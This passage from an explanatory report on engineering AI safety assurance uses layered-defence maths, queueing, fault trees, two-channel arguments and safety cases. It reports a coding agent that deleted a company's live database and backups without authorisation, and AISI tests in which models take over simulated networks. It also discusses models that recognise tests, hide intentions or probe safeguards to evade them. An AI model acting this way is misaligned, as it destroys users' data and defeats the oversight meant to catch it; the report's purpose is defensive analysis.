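which is 45 in the same example. A sixth layer would multiply the first number by ten but add only nine to the second. In the extreme case where an attacker fails once against each layer and then knows how to beat it, 2n attempts are enough.

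The defender then has to catch the attacker before those attempts run out. If each attempt has a probability d of detection, an attacker who needs 45 attempts escapes detection with probability (1 − d)⁴⁵. When layers are hard to break, detection is weak and there are N_A separate attackers, Lohn finds that a defence is viable only if

nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

In practice, the left side should be well above 1. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers (natural logarithm about 11.5) and 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break (p = 5%), and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The left side is then 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and the chance that any attacker succeeds is a little under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed to break each layer, or the detection rate would reduce this chance to about one in 100 million.

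Lohn concludes that defenders have some chance of holding out, because small improvements in their layers can offset exponential growth in the number of attackers. But small declines in those layers have an equally large effect in the attackers' favour. The next table changes only the detection rate in Lohn's example.

| Attempts detected | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% |
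| 5% | 4% |
| 4% | 59% |
| 3% | over 99.9% |

A more capable attacker would probably both need fewer attempts and hide them better, which would weaken the defence twice over.

Faster attacks are also more likely to escape detection. If defenders detect intruders at a constant rate of r per hour, an attack that lasts T hours escapes detection with probability e^(−rT). Lohn points out that this probability stays the same if attackers and defenders speed up equally, although faster attackers can make more attempts. If only the attackers speed up, their chance of escaping detection increases exponentially. Defenders can respond by slowing everyone down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

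Lohn's models are simplified and use illustrative numbers. They assume that a defender who detects an attacker can repair every broken layer, and that attackers do not share what they learn. They also leave out the possibility that repairing a flaw one attacker found may stop others from using it. Repair is easy if it means changing a password, but harder if the flaw is in how an AI model learned to refuse requests. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it where the developer cannot monitor its use. The developer's detection rate is then zero, and no number of layers within the model can satisfy Lohn's condition.

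### Reviewers who fall behind

Human reviewers can become overloaded quite suddenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for the average time between an alert's arrival and a reviewer's decision on it. If a alerts arrive per hour and the reviewers can handle c per hour, the average is

W = 1/(c − a)

The formula assumes that arrival and review times vary at random. With reviewers who can handle ten alerts an hour, it gives:

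| Alerts per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

Going from 5 alerts an hour to 8 adds 18 minutes to the delay, whereas going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine hours. If every action waits for approval, the only harm is that work stops, but operators will then be under pressure to let actions go ahead without review.

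Suppose alerts rise to 12 an hour and the operator lets the excess through. One alert in six then gets no review. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the dangerous actions they see, exceeding capacity by only a fifth raises human review's overall miss rate from 5% to 21%. Reviewers might also hurry, in which case the miss rate would rise without any visible backlog.

Layers that refer doubtful cases to the same people share this weakness, and each new layer adds alerts. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 10,000 false alarms in a million replies, which would take reviewers 1,000 hours at six minutes each. An attacker could also overload the reviewers by setting off harmless alerts. Lohn suggests that AI might help people investigate more false alarms, but an AI assistant could miss the same things as the monitor that raised the alert.

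The queueing formula is a mathematical model, not specific to AI, that shows why delays should rise sharply near full capacity. An operator would have to measure separately how many dangerous actions tired or hurried reviewers would approve.

### The search for an exact threshold

Percolation theory, a branch of probability that studies when connected paths appear across a random network, has exact results about sudden changes of this kind. *Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (2020) applies it to malware that spreads between connected household and industrial devices. The paper proves that malware has some chance of spreading without limit until the density of firewalls passes a critical value, above which the chance is zero. *Percolation Model of Insider Threats to Assess the Optimum Number of Rules* (2014) uses a one-dimensional percolation model to study how an organisation's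 rules restrict a disloyal employee.

No comparable theorem for AI safeguards appears to exist. The firewall results would not carry over easily. They describe very large networks with firewalls placed at random, while an AI developer uses a few layers in a chosen order and the attacker picks the route. An exact threshold also requires an infinite network, and in a finite one the change is more gradual.

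*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a critical value for the adequacy of a system's safeguards but gives no number for it. According to the paper, reliability may decline gradually, some settings may need several criteria, and crossing the critical value would reveal a weakness in the safeguards but would not prove that a catastrophe follows.

### A chain of 32 steps

The best measurements of multi-stage attacks come from testing AI models against computer networks. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so testers can measure partial progress. Each step is like a layer of defence that the agent has to get past.

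If an agent succeeds at each step with probability s and stops at its first failure, it completes all 32 steps with probability s³². This is 3% when s is 90%, 19% when s is 95%, and 72% when s is 99%. The average number of steps completed is s(1 − s³²)/(1 − s), so a tester can estimate s from the average and then predict how often the agent will finish.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for two Anthropic models, each given ten attempts. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the average number of steps.

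| Model | Average steps completed | Success per step that fits | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | About 2 in 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 4 or 5 in 10 | 3 |

Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points doubles the predicted number of completions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That would take a 98.4% success rate per step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

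The simple chain explains how completions can jump from none to many, but it fits the results only roughly. Both models finished less often than it predicts. With ten attempts each, this could be chance, or a few steps could be much harder than the rest. On the same range, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models stall like this because they lack hacking skill or because they cannot carry out long plans.

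Agents could also retry failed steps until they had used 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The network had no active defenders and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show how attack steps combine but don't measure how often a defended company would lose control of its network.

### Whether anyone can forecast the jump

Some of the suddenness comes from the choice of measure. Counting only completed attacks gives an agent no credit for getting through 31 of 32 steps. With Mythos Preview, the completion rate rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. Similarly, an operator who counts only breaches may see none for a long time and then many. An operator who measures each layer would see its miss rate rise gradually, for example from 10% to 15% to 20%. If the layers fail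 independently, their joint miss rate is the product of the separate rates, so the operator could extend those trends to predict roughly when breaches will begin.

This argument is sound but limited, and it is a good reason to measure individual layers as well as breaches. But a safety claim has to count completed attacks, because only they cause the catastrophe, even if the other measures change smoothly. The forecast also depends on each layer's miss rate continuing to change at a steady pace, and errors multiply across layers. If the operator predicts a miss rate of 20% for each of five layers and the true rate is 30%, the predicted joint rate is too low by a factor of 7.6.

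Forecasts of AI hacking ability have recently been too low. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. It then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because they had nearly reached the limit of what its tests could measure.

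For a later test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row support a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

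The jump was probably less abrupt than it looks from these counts, since they don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists several ways the test favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, one of the network's standard protections was disabled for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Automated protection software was running, but no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable team of defenders.

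How much a team would help depends partly on how quickly it could act. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If a team detects intruders at a constant rate and takes ten hours on average to notice one, then by the formula for delay an attack of 42.6 hours would escape notice 1.4% of the time and one of 15.4 hours 21% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and an attack of that length would escape notice 59% of the time.

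## Building a dependable system around an undependable model

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, and tried to fix a problem with its credentials by deleting a storage volume. That volume turned out to hold the live data. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, which required no confirmation. The recent backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, so the newest remaining backup was three months old.

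PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. A more reliable model might have avoided the mistake, but two changes that don't require a better model would also have helped. The company would have kept its data if the agent's credential had not worked on live storage, and it would have lost much less if the backups had been stored somewhere else.

Reliability engineers find such changes by starting from the harm and working backwards. In the example below, a company's agent carries out 1,000 maintenance tasks a day on the production database its customers rely on. The company and its figures are invented.

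### From a harmful outcome to a tolerable rate

The company first lists the outcomes it wants to prevent. The main one is the permanent loss of customer data, since a deletion that it can undo in ten minutes is only a nuisance. The list also includes leaked records and wrong values that nobody notices.

Hazard analysis then looks for ways in which each harm could come about. In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, engineers take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if it departed from the plan in certain standard ways. The company can do the same with the commands its agent sends:

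- More than intended: the agent deletes a whole table instead of one customer's records.
- Other than intended: it sends the right command to the wrong database.
- Too early: it deletes the old records before it has finished copying them.
- As well as: the command deletes the backups along with the data.

The PocketOS agent made two of these mistakes at once. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports another case of an agent using the wrong database. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

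*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption fits language models poorly because they work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. An engineer can't list every reason a model might have for deleting a database, but can come much closer to listing the ways data could disappear, because a database accepts a limited set of commands.

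Next, the company sets a tolerable rate, say one permanent loss of data in 100 years. That choice depends on money and customers, and testing can't settle it. At 365,000 tasks a year, the limit is one loss in 36.5 million tasks. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that directly would take about 110 million tasks without a loss, or 300 years of the agent's work. So the company has to build its claim from parts it can test faster.

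### A fault tree for the database

Nuclear engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems they could not test to failure. They trace the paths from an initial fault to a harm, then estimate how likely each path is and how severe its consequences would be. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and its possible causes below. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the harm, their rates add up, as long as they are small. If all of them must occur, their probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent.

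The company allots half of its limit to deletions by the agent, which allows one such loss in 200 years. It keeps the other half for unnoticed errors and stolen credentials. A small program, called the gate, checks every command before it reaches the database. The agent causes a permanent loss if it sends a destructive command that nobody requested, the gate fails to block it, and the company can't restore the data.

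| Quantity | Value | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested destructive commands | 1 in 10,000 tasks, or 36.5 a year | Count from the gate's logs |
| Share that the gate misses | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 varied test commands, all blocked |
| Share of restores that fail | 1 in 100 | 300 practice restores, all successful |
| Share that bypass the gate and also delete the backups | 1 in 1,000 | Guess |

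If the top three rows are independent, the expected number of losses is 36.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000365 a year, or about one every 2,700 years. That is nearly 14 times better than the limit.

The last row is a common cause. PocketOS lost its data this way because one credential gave access to both the data and the backups. If one destructive command in 1,000 uses such a credential, the company should expect 0.0365 losses a year, or about one every 27 years. The common cause alone exceeds the limit sevenfold and contributes 100 times as much as the rest of the tree, but its probability is the only guess in the table. An audit can find and remove powerful credentials, but it can't measure how often the agent will come across one the auditors missed.

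As with any test result, the first two numbers in the table may not hold for a new model or for different commands.

Safeguards that look separate can also share a common cause of failure. In HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, Crane says Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's project rules "failed simultaneously". Both were text that the same model had to read and obey, so a fault tree should not treat them as independent. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* similarly concludes that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls.

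A fault tree includes only the branches somebody thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by having assessors search methodically for severe risks, including unprecedented ones, instead of selecting well-known hazards. It names AI systems' adaptability and inscrutability among the main obstacles. A methodical search should find more branches, but nobody can calculate the probability of a branch it misses.

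### A state in which the system can safely stop

When a safeguard detects trouble, there must be a safe action it can take. A nuclear reactor can shut down. The database gate can reject the command, leave the data unchanged, withdraw the agent's credential and pass the task to a person.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the gate interrupts the agent halfway through moving records, some may end up in neither place. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect all together or not at all. Tasks that span several systems are harder to stop safely. If an agent has refunded a customer but not yet cancelled the order, it can't safely stop there, and a database transaction can't recover the money. The designer has to find a safe stopping point for every step of such a task, or prevent the agent from starting the task on its own.

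### The two-channel argument

The fault tree multiplied the gate's miss rate by the agent's error rate. That is wrong if the gate is more likely to miss the commands the agent gets wrong, as often happens with layered safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the two parts fail independently.

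Their argument grew out of the Sizewell B power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The hard-wired backup was so simple that such a claim was at least plausible. Either system could shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby call a complex part like the main system channel A and a simple one like the backup channel B. They call B perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. The argument has three steps:

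1. If B is perfect, the whole system never fails, because B acts whenever A doesn't.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails.
3. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about B. It is equally true on easy and hard demands, so a failure of A on one particular demand is no more likely if B is imperfect.

Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

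The overlap between the two channels' difficult cases doesn't matter here, because step 2 already assumes that it is complete.

Suppose the company's gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If the agent issues 36.5 destructive commands a year, the expected number that get through is at most 0.0365 a year. If 1,000 companies had such gates, about 999 would never see a destructive command get through, so the figure does not mean that each company would see one every 27 years. The calculation assumes that the remaining company's gate would stop no destructive commands.

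### What the simple channel must be

Channel B has to meet strict conditions for the product to hold:

- B must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. The best evidence is a precise specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure.
- It must be able to bring the system to a safe state without A's cooperation.
- It should share as little as possible with A. If the agent and the gate both rely on the same label to tell production from staging, a wrong label defeats both.
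- If the final tests or proofs reveal a fault, the claim of perfection is gone. Littlewood and Rushby say that the developer must then replace the channel entirely.

A second language model can't serve as B, because nobody could credibly claim that it never fails. A long list of rules for spotting dangerous commands, such as the 174 that Yang tested, can't serve as B either, because testing has shown that it misses some. The company's gate might instead accept only 20 fixed forms of command, each with a limit on how many records it can change.

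The probability that B is imperfect remains an expert's judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests estimating the probability from the operating records of earlier, similar systems. That would be more helpful to a company if its gate resembles many older ones than if it has built something new. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a chance of failure so small that it makes no practical difference.

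An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected. Someone who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with an extra term, C, the probability of a fault common to both:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying A by B and adding C gives a total of about 1 in 50,000. If A's and B's figures both improve to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total can't fall below C. British assessors commonly reject claims stronger than about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 because they always retain some doubt of this kind.

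Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed an alternative to C in which the assessor multiplies the claimed failure limits for A and B and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident in a limit of 1 in 10,000 for A and 90% confident in the same limit for B can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, which leaves up to a 15% chance that this very strong claim is wrong.

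Even a perfect channel B can fail to prevent an accident if its requirements are wrong. Burns and Littlewood apply the two-channel argument to computers that must respond before a deadline in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. B runs only the critical functions, so that engineers can analyse its timing completely. But if the deadline is too late to keep an aircraft stable, both channels can meet it and the aircraft can still crash. Similarly, a gate that allows the deletion of "inactive" customers offers no protection if "inactive" is badly defined.

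A hostile model can break step 3's assumption that B's faults don't affect how often A fails, by probing the gate and sending a destructive command only after it finds a weakness. The bound is then just P(B is imperfect), which for the company is 1 in 1,000. That is still a useful limit for an untrusted model, but a better record from the model no longer lowers it.

### Checking the system while it runs

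An aircraft in flight can't shut down as a reactor can. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend their argument to monitored architectures, in which A does all the work and B only watches it. If B raises an alarm, other systems ignore A's output and something else takes over. Aviation guidelines allow the main channel in this design to be less dependable. A system that needs Level A assurance, the highest level, can combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor.

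In runtime verification, engineers write a property in a formal language, and software turns it into a monitor that provably raises an alarm as soon as the system violates the property. The difficult part is choosing the right property, as two incidents described by Littlewood and Rushby show.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. The computer that moved fuel between tanks was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This could have triggered an alarm much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false ones.

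In 1997, an American Airlines A300 stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that threshold as faulty data, and it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have helped.

For the database, a good property would concern the data instead of the agent's instructions. A monitor might suspend the agent if more than 1% of customer records disappear within an hour without approval. This would catch a mass deletion whatever command caused it. A false alarm would do little harm, since somebody only has to confirm that a large customer closed its account. But the monitor acts after the first 1% has gone, so the company still needs a way to restore those records.

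### Trusting the model as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI systems in general. Engineers normally assure a critical component by understanding almost everything it can do, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would instead surround the model with simpler components, called guards, and base the safety argument on the guards.

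The approach works less well when a guard has to interpret the world. A guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first recognise them, which also requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in this kind of guard, including combining different methods and limiting each one to a narrow set of conditions. They see a range of positions between trusting only conventional guards and trying to make the AI itself trustworthy.

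The database gate is near the conventional end because it can parse a command exactly. It can determine that a command deletes one customer's records, but not whether the customer requested the deletion.

### Reducing what depends on the model

Designers can also make a model safer by restricting what it can do. Suppose only one in 100 of the company's tasks requires deleting anything, and the agent makes mistakes equally often on all tasks. If the company withholds permission to delete during the other 99, dangerous commands fall from 36.5 a year to about one every three years, even though the agent's error rate is unchanged. With one restore in 100 failing, the expected rate of permanent loss is one in about 270 years, which meets the limit without any gate.

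This calculation holds only if the database enforces the restriction and the agent can't find a stronger credential. Techzine reports that the PocketOS agent used a token that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad permissions. A token like that would bring back the common cause from the fault tree.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from each mistake. The database can mark records as deleted and erase them 30 days later, using a credential the agent never holds. A wrong deletion then becomes permanent only if nobody notices it for a month. This doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as emailing customer records to a stranger.

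Limits on use keep the operating profile close to the one the company tested. The company might give the agent only listed kinds of task and cap the number of records it can change in an hour. It would then test any new kind of task before letting the agent attempt it on live data.

These measures need not apply equally to everything an agent does. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much an agent may do alone: the consequences of an error, whether people can reverse it, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed the task is to attackers. An agent could add an index to speed up searches without asking, since the company can check the result and remove the index. Permanently erasing a customer's data on request should require a person's approval. However good the automated checks are, Ghanem would still have people decide what the specification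 should require, remain accountable for the outcome, and be able to halt the system as a last resort.

### The cost to general-purpose agents

The main objection to these restrictions is that they remove much of what makes a general-purpose agent valuable. The company might want the same agent to read customers' emails, search the web, write and run programs, and repair whatever it finds broken. A list of 20 commands can't cover that work. A gate that accepts arbitrary programs must predict what they will do, and it can't do that while staying simple enough for anyone to call it perfect. The operating profile also changes whenever an employee thinks of a new use. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that general-purpose systems are difficult subjects for hazard analysis, which normally starts from a definite function.

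Commercial pressure also favours open access. Jacobs notes that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers, and that Crane thought the platform encouraged the way he used Cursor.

Supporters of the systems approach can reply that an agent's effects can be limited even if its thinking is open-ended. The company could let the agent write and run any program on an isolated copy of the database. The agent would then submit a list of proposed changes, and the gate would apply those that match a permitted form and send the rest to a person. Channel B could then be simple again, because it would examine the proposed changes and not the programs that produced them.

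This design makes the agent less useful. If 5% of its 1,000 daily tasks need approval and each takes six minutes to review, the company must pay for five hours of a reviewer's time every day. An urgent repair at night must wait until a reviewer is available. The copy will not show a fault that occurs only under live traffic, and it gives the company a second set of customer records to protect. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that simple guards can intervene crudely or unnecessarily. There seem to be no published measurements of how much useful work such restrictions prevent.

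The company can recover some of that usefulness by allowing more kinds of change, but each addition makes the gate more complicated. If the chance that the gate is imperfect rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the two-channel bound becomes 100 times weaker.

This compromise is impossible for some harmful outcomes. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the answer itself is dangerous, and nobody can undo the harm once a person has read it. The developer can restrict who uses the model or which subjects it discusses. But the developer needs another AI model to judge individual answers on the remaining subjects, and the two-channel argument then no longer applies.

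## Safety cases, standards and outside checks

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company with the database had logs, test results, practice restores and one guess, but someone still has to argue that together these show the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers in these industries start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system.

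### How a safety case is built

A safety case has five parts:

- The claim is what the developer wants to show, for example that a risk is below some limit.
- Sub-claims are statements that together imply the claim.
- Evidence, such as test results or proofs, supports the sub-claims.
- Assumptions are things the argument relies on but does not establish.
- Defeaters are stated reasons the argument might be wrong.

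In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of a safety case's argument to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. This can require more evidence, but it leaves doubt only about the sub-claims, and people can add that doubt up. If a case has 20 sub-claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

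*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make that argument as models become more capable.

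Suppose a developer wants to use a new model inside the company for a year, as a coding and research agent. The claim is that the model has at most a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe by acting against the developer during that year. A sketch of the case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed every way the model could cause a catastrophe | Hazard analysis, past incidents | The model has no important skill that nobody has noticed | Testers failed to draw out its full abilities |
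| The chance of a serious attempt during the year is at most 1 in 1,000 | Simulated work, audits of the model's internals | The model behaves in use as it does in tests | The model recognises the tests |
| The safeguards would miss such an attempt at most 1 time in 1,000 | Testers' attacks on the complete stack | The testers evade safeguards as well as the model could | The model finds a route the testers missed |
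| The model, its tools and its safeguards stay as tested | Release records, access controls | Staff report every change | An employee connects the model to a new system |

Multiplying the two figures gives one in a million. The sub-claim about attempts is the most doubtful. By the 3/p rule, supporting it by testing alone would take 3,000 simulated years of the company's work without an attempt, and the model would have to mistake the simulations for real work. Multiplying the figures is also doubtful, because a model that hides its intentions during tests might wait to act until it expects the safeguards to fail.

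### How doubt about the argument limits the number

As with a proof whose world model may be wrong, doubt about a safety case adds to the risk that it can claim. If the risk is p when the argument is sound and r when it is unsound, and s is the probability that it is unsound, the overall risk is

(1 − s)p + sr

A developer who claims a risk of one in a million, with a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, gets these results:

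| Risk if the argument is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Unknown, so assumed certain | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The safety case alone can't justify a risk of one in a million. To get close, the developer needs separate evidence that the risk would stay low even if the argument were wrong. In the sketch, suppose the sub-claim about attempts has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the model will certainly make an attempt. If the safeguards still miss only 1 attempt in 1,000, the overall risk is 1 in 91,000, or 11 times the limit.

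If the developer in that example claimed a risk of one in a billion instead of one in a million, the overall risk would fall only from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 100,000. Keeping the one-in-a-million claim but reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall risk to 1 in 500,000.

A second argument that supports the same claim on different grounds can reduce the doubt. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. But arguments can share weaknesses, just as safeguards do. By the formula for joint misses, a correlation of only 0.1 raises that chance to about 1 in 900. Two arguments that both rely on the model's behaviour in tests would probably be more correlated than that.

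The 1% is a judgement, because nobody has a long record of how safety cases for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) have turned out. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) measures confidence in a claim by the uncertainty in the quantity it concerns, such as a sensor's accuracy. This works if engineers have chosen the right quantity and tested it under the right conditions, which is doubtful when a model recognises that it is being tested.

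### What AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have published

AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a case based on control measures. According to Feakins and colleagues, one claim in the cyber template is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". This claim is absolute, with no probability attached, and test results can't establish it. Feakins and colleagues also object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim, without an argument for why the evidence supports it.

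In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It published only sketches of safety cases and expected that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports under a policy it adopted in February 2026. In a 2025 pilot report, it called the risk of sabotage by its models very low but not completely negligible, and gave no probability. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report and also mentions no numerical target.

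OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models show new behaviour at each level of capability.

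The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training. They therefore don't amount to a case for releasing a model. The guidelines recommend cleaning the training tasks so that models aren't rewarded for cheating, attacking the sandboxes (the isolated environments where models train) to find gaps, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They also recommend that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress.

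According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

OpenAI's introduction and the press accounts give no figure for a tolerable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Each time, the company asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, so the reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable.

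In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi writes that fully adopting the guidelines would be far better than current practice, but he doubts it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the reliance on lists. A developer can complete every item without showing that the items together make a catastrophe unlikely.

### What existing standards ask of machine learning

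IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety equipment, predates modern AI models. Its 2010 edition mentions AI as a way to correct faults and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. It also lets developers use an existing program's operating record as evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who wants approval at SIL 3 for an operating system that has run for about 100 million hours without a failure. That is more than twice the hours needed for 99% confidence. But the new use must have exactly the same operating profile as the old one, and the record must include every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood see no way to demonstrate this match for an operating system, because its long sequences of inputs almost never repeat. Conversations with a language model almost never repeat either, and many of the model's failures go unrecorded.

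Newer standards deal with machine learning directly:

- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers must work out what the AI component has to do from the hazards of the whole vehicle, control the quality of its data, and argue that it meets its safety requirements.
- UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists subjects the case must address, including machine learning. It sets no failure rate of its own.
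- Guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued in 2024 asks developers to define the conditions in which a machine-learning component will operate, and to show that its training data cover them. It does not cover components that continue to learn in service.

These standards all assume a component with a defined function and a limited set of conditions, such as recognising pedestrians from a moving car. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and engineers often can't define its correct output. The standards also treat unsafe behaviour as an error and don't cover the possibility that a model might behave unsafely on purpose and conceal it.

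A company could still use a general-purpose model for one narrow function in a product that the standards cover. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that manufacturers build their safety cases from those of their suppliers. The model's developer would then have to supply a case that covers the manufacturer's particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for safety cases from developers of frontier models, does not address the companies that build products on those models, so the connection between the two cases remains to be worked out.

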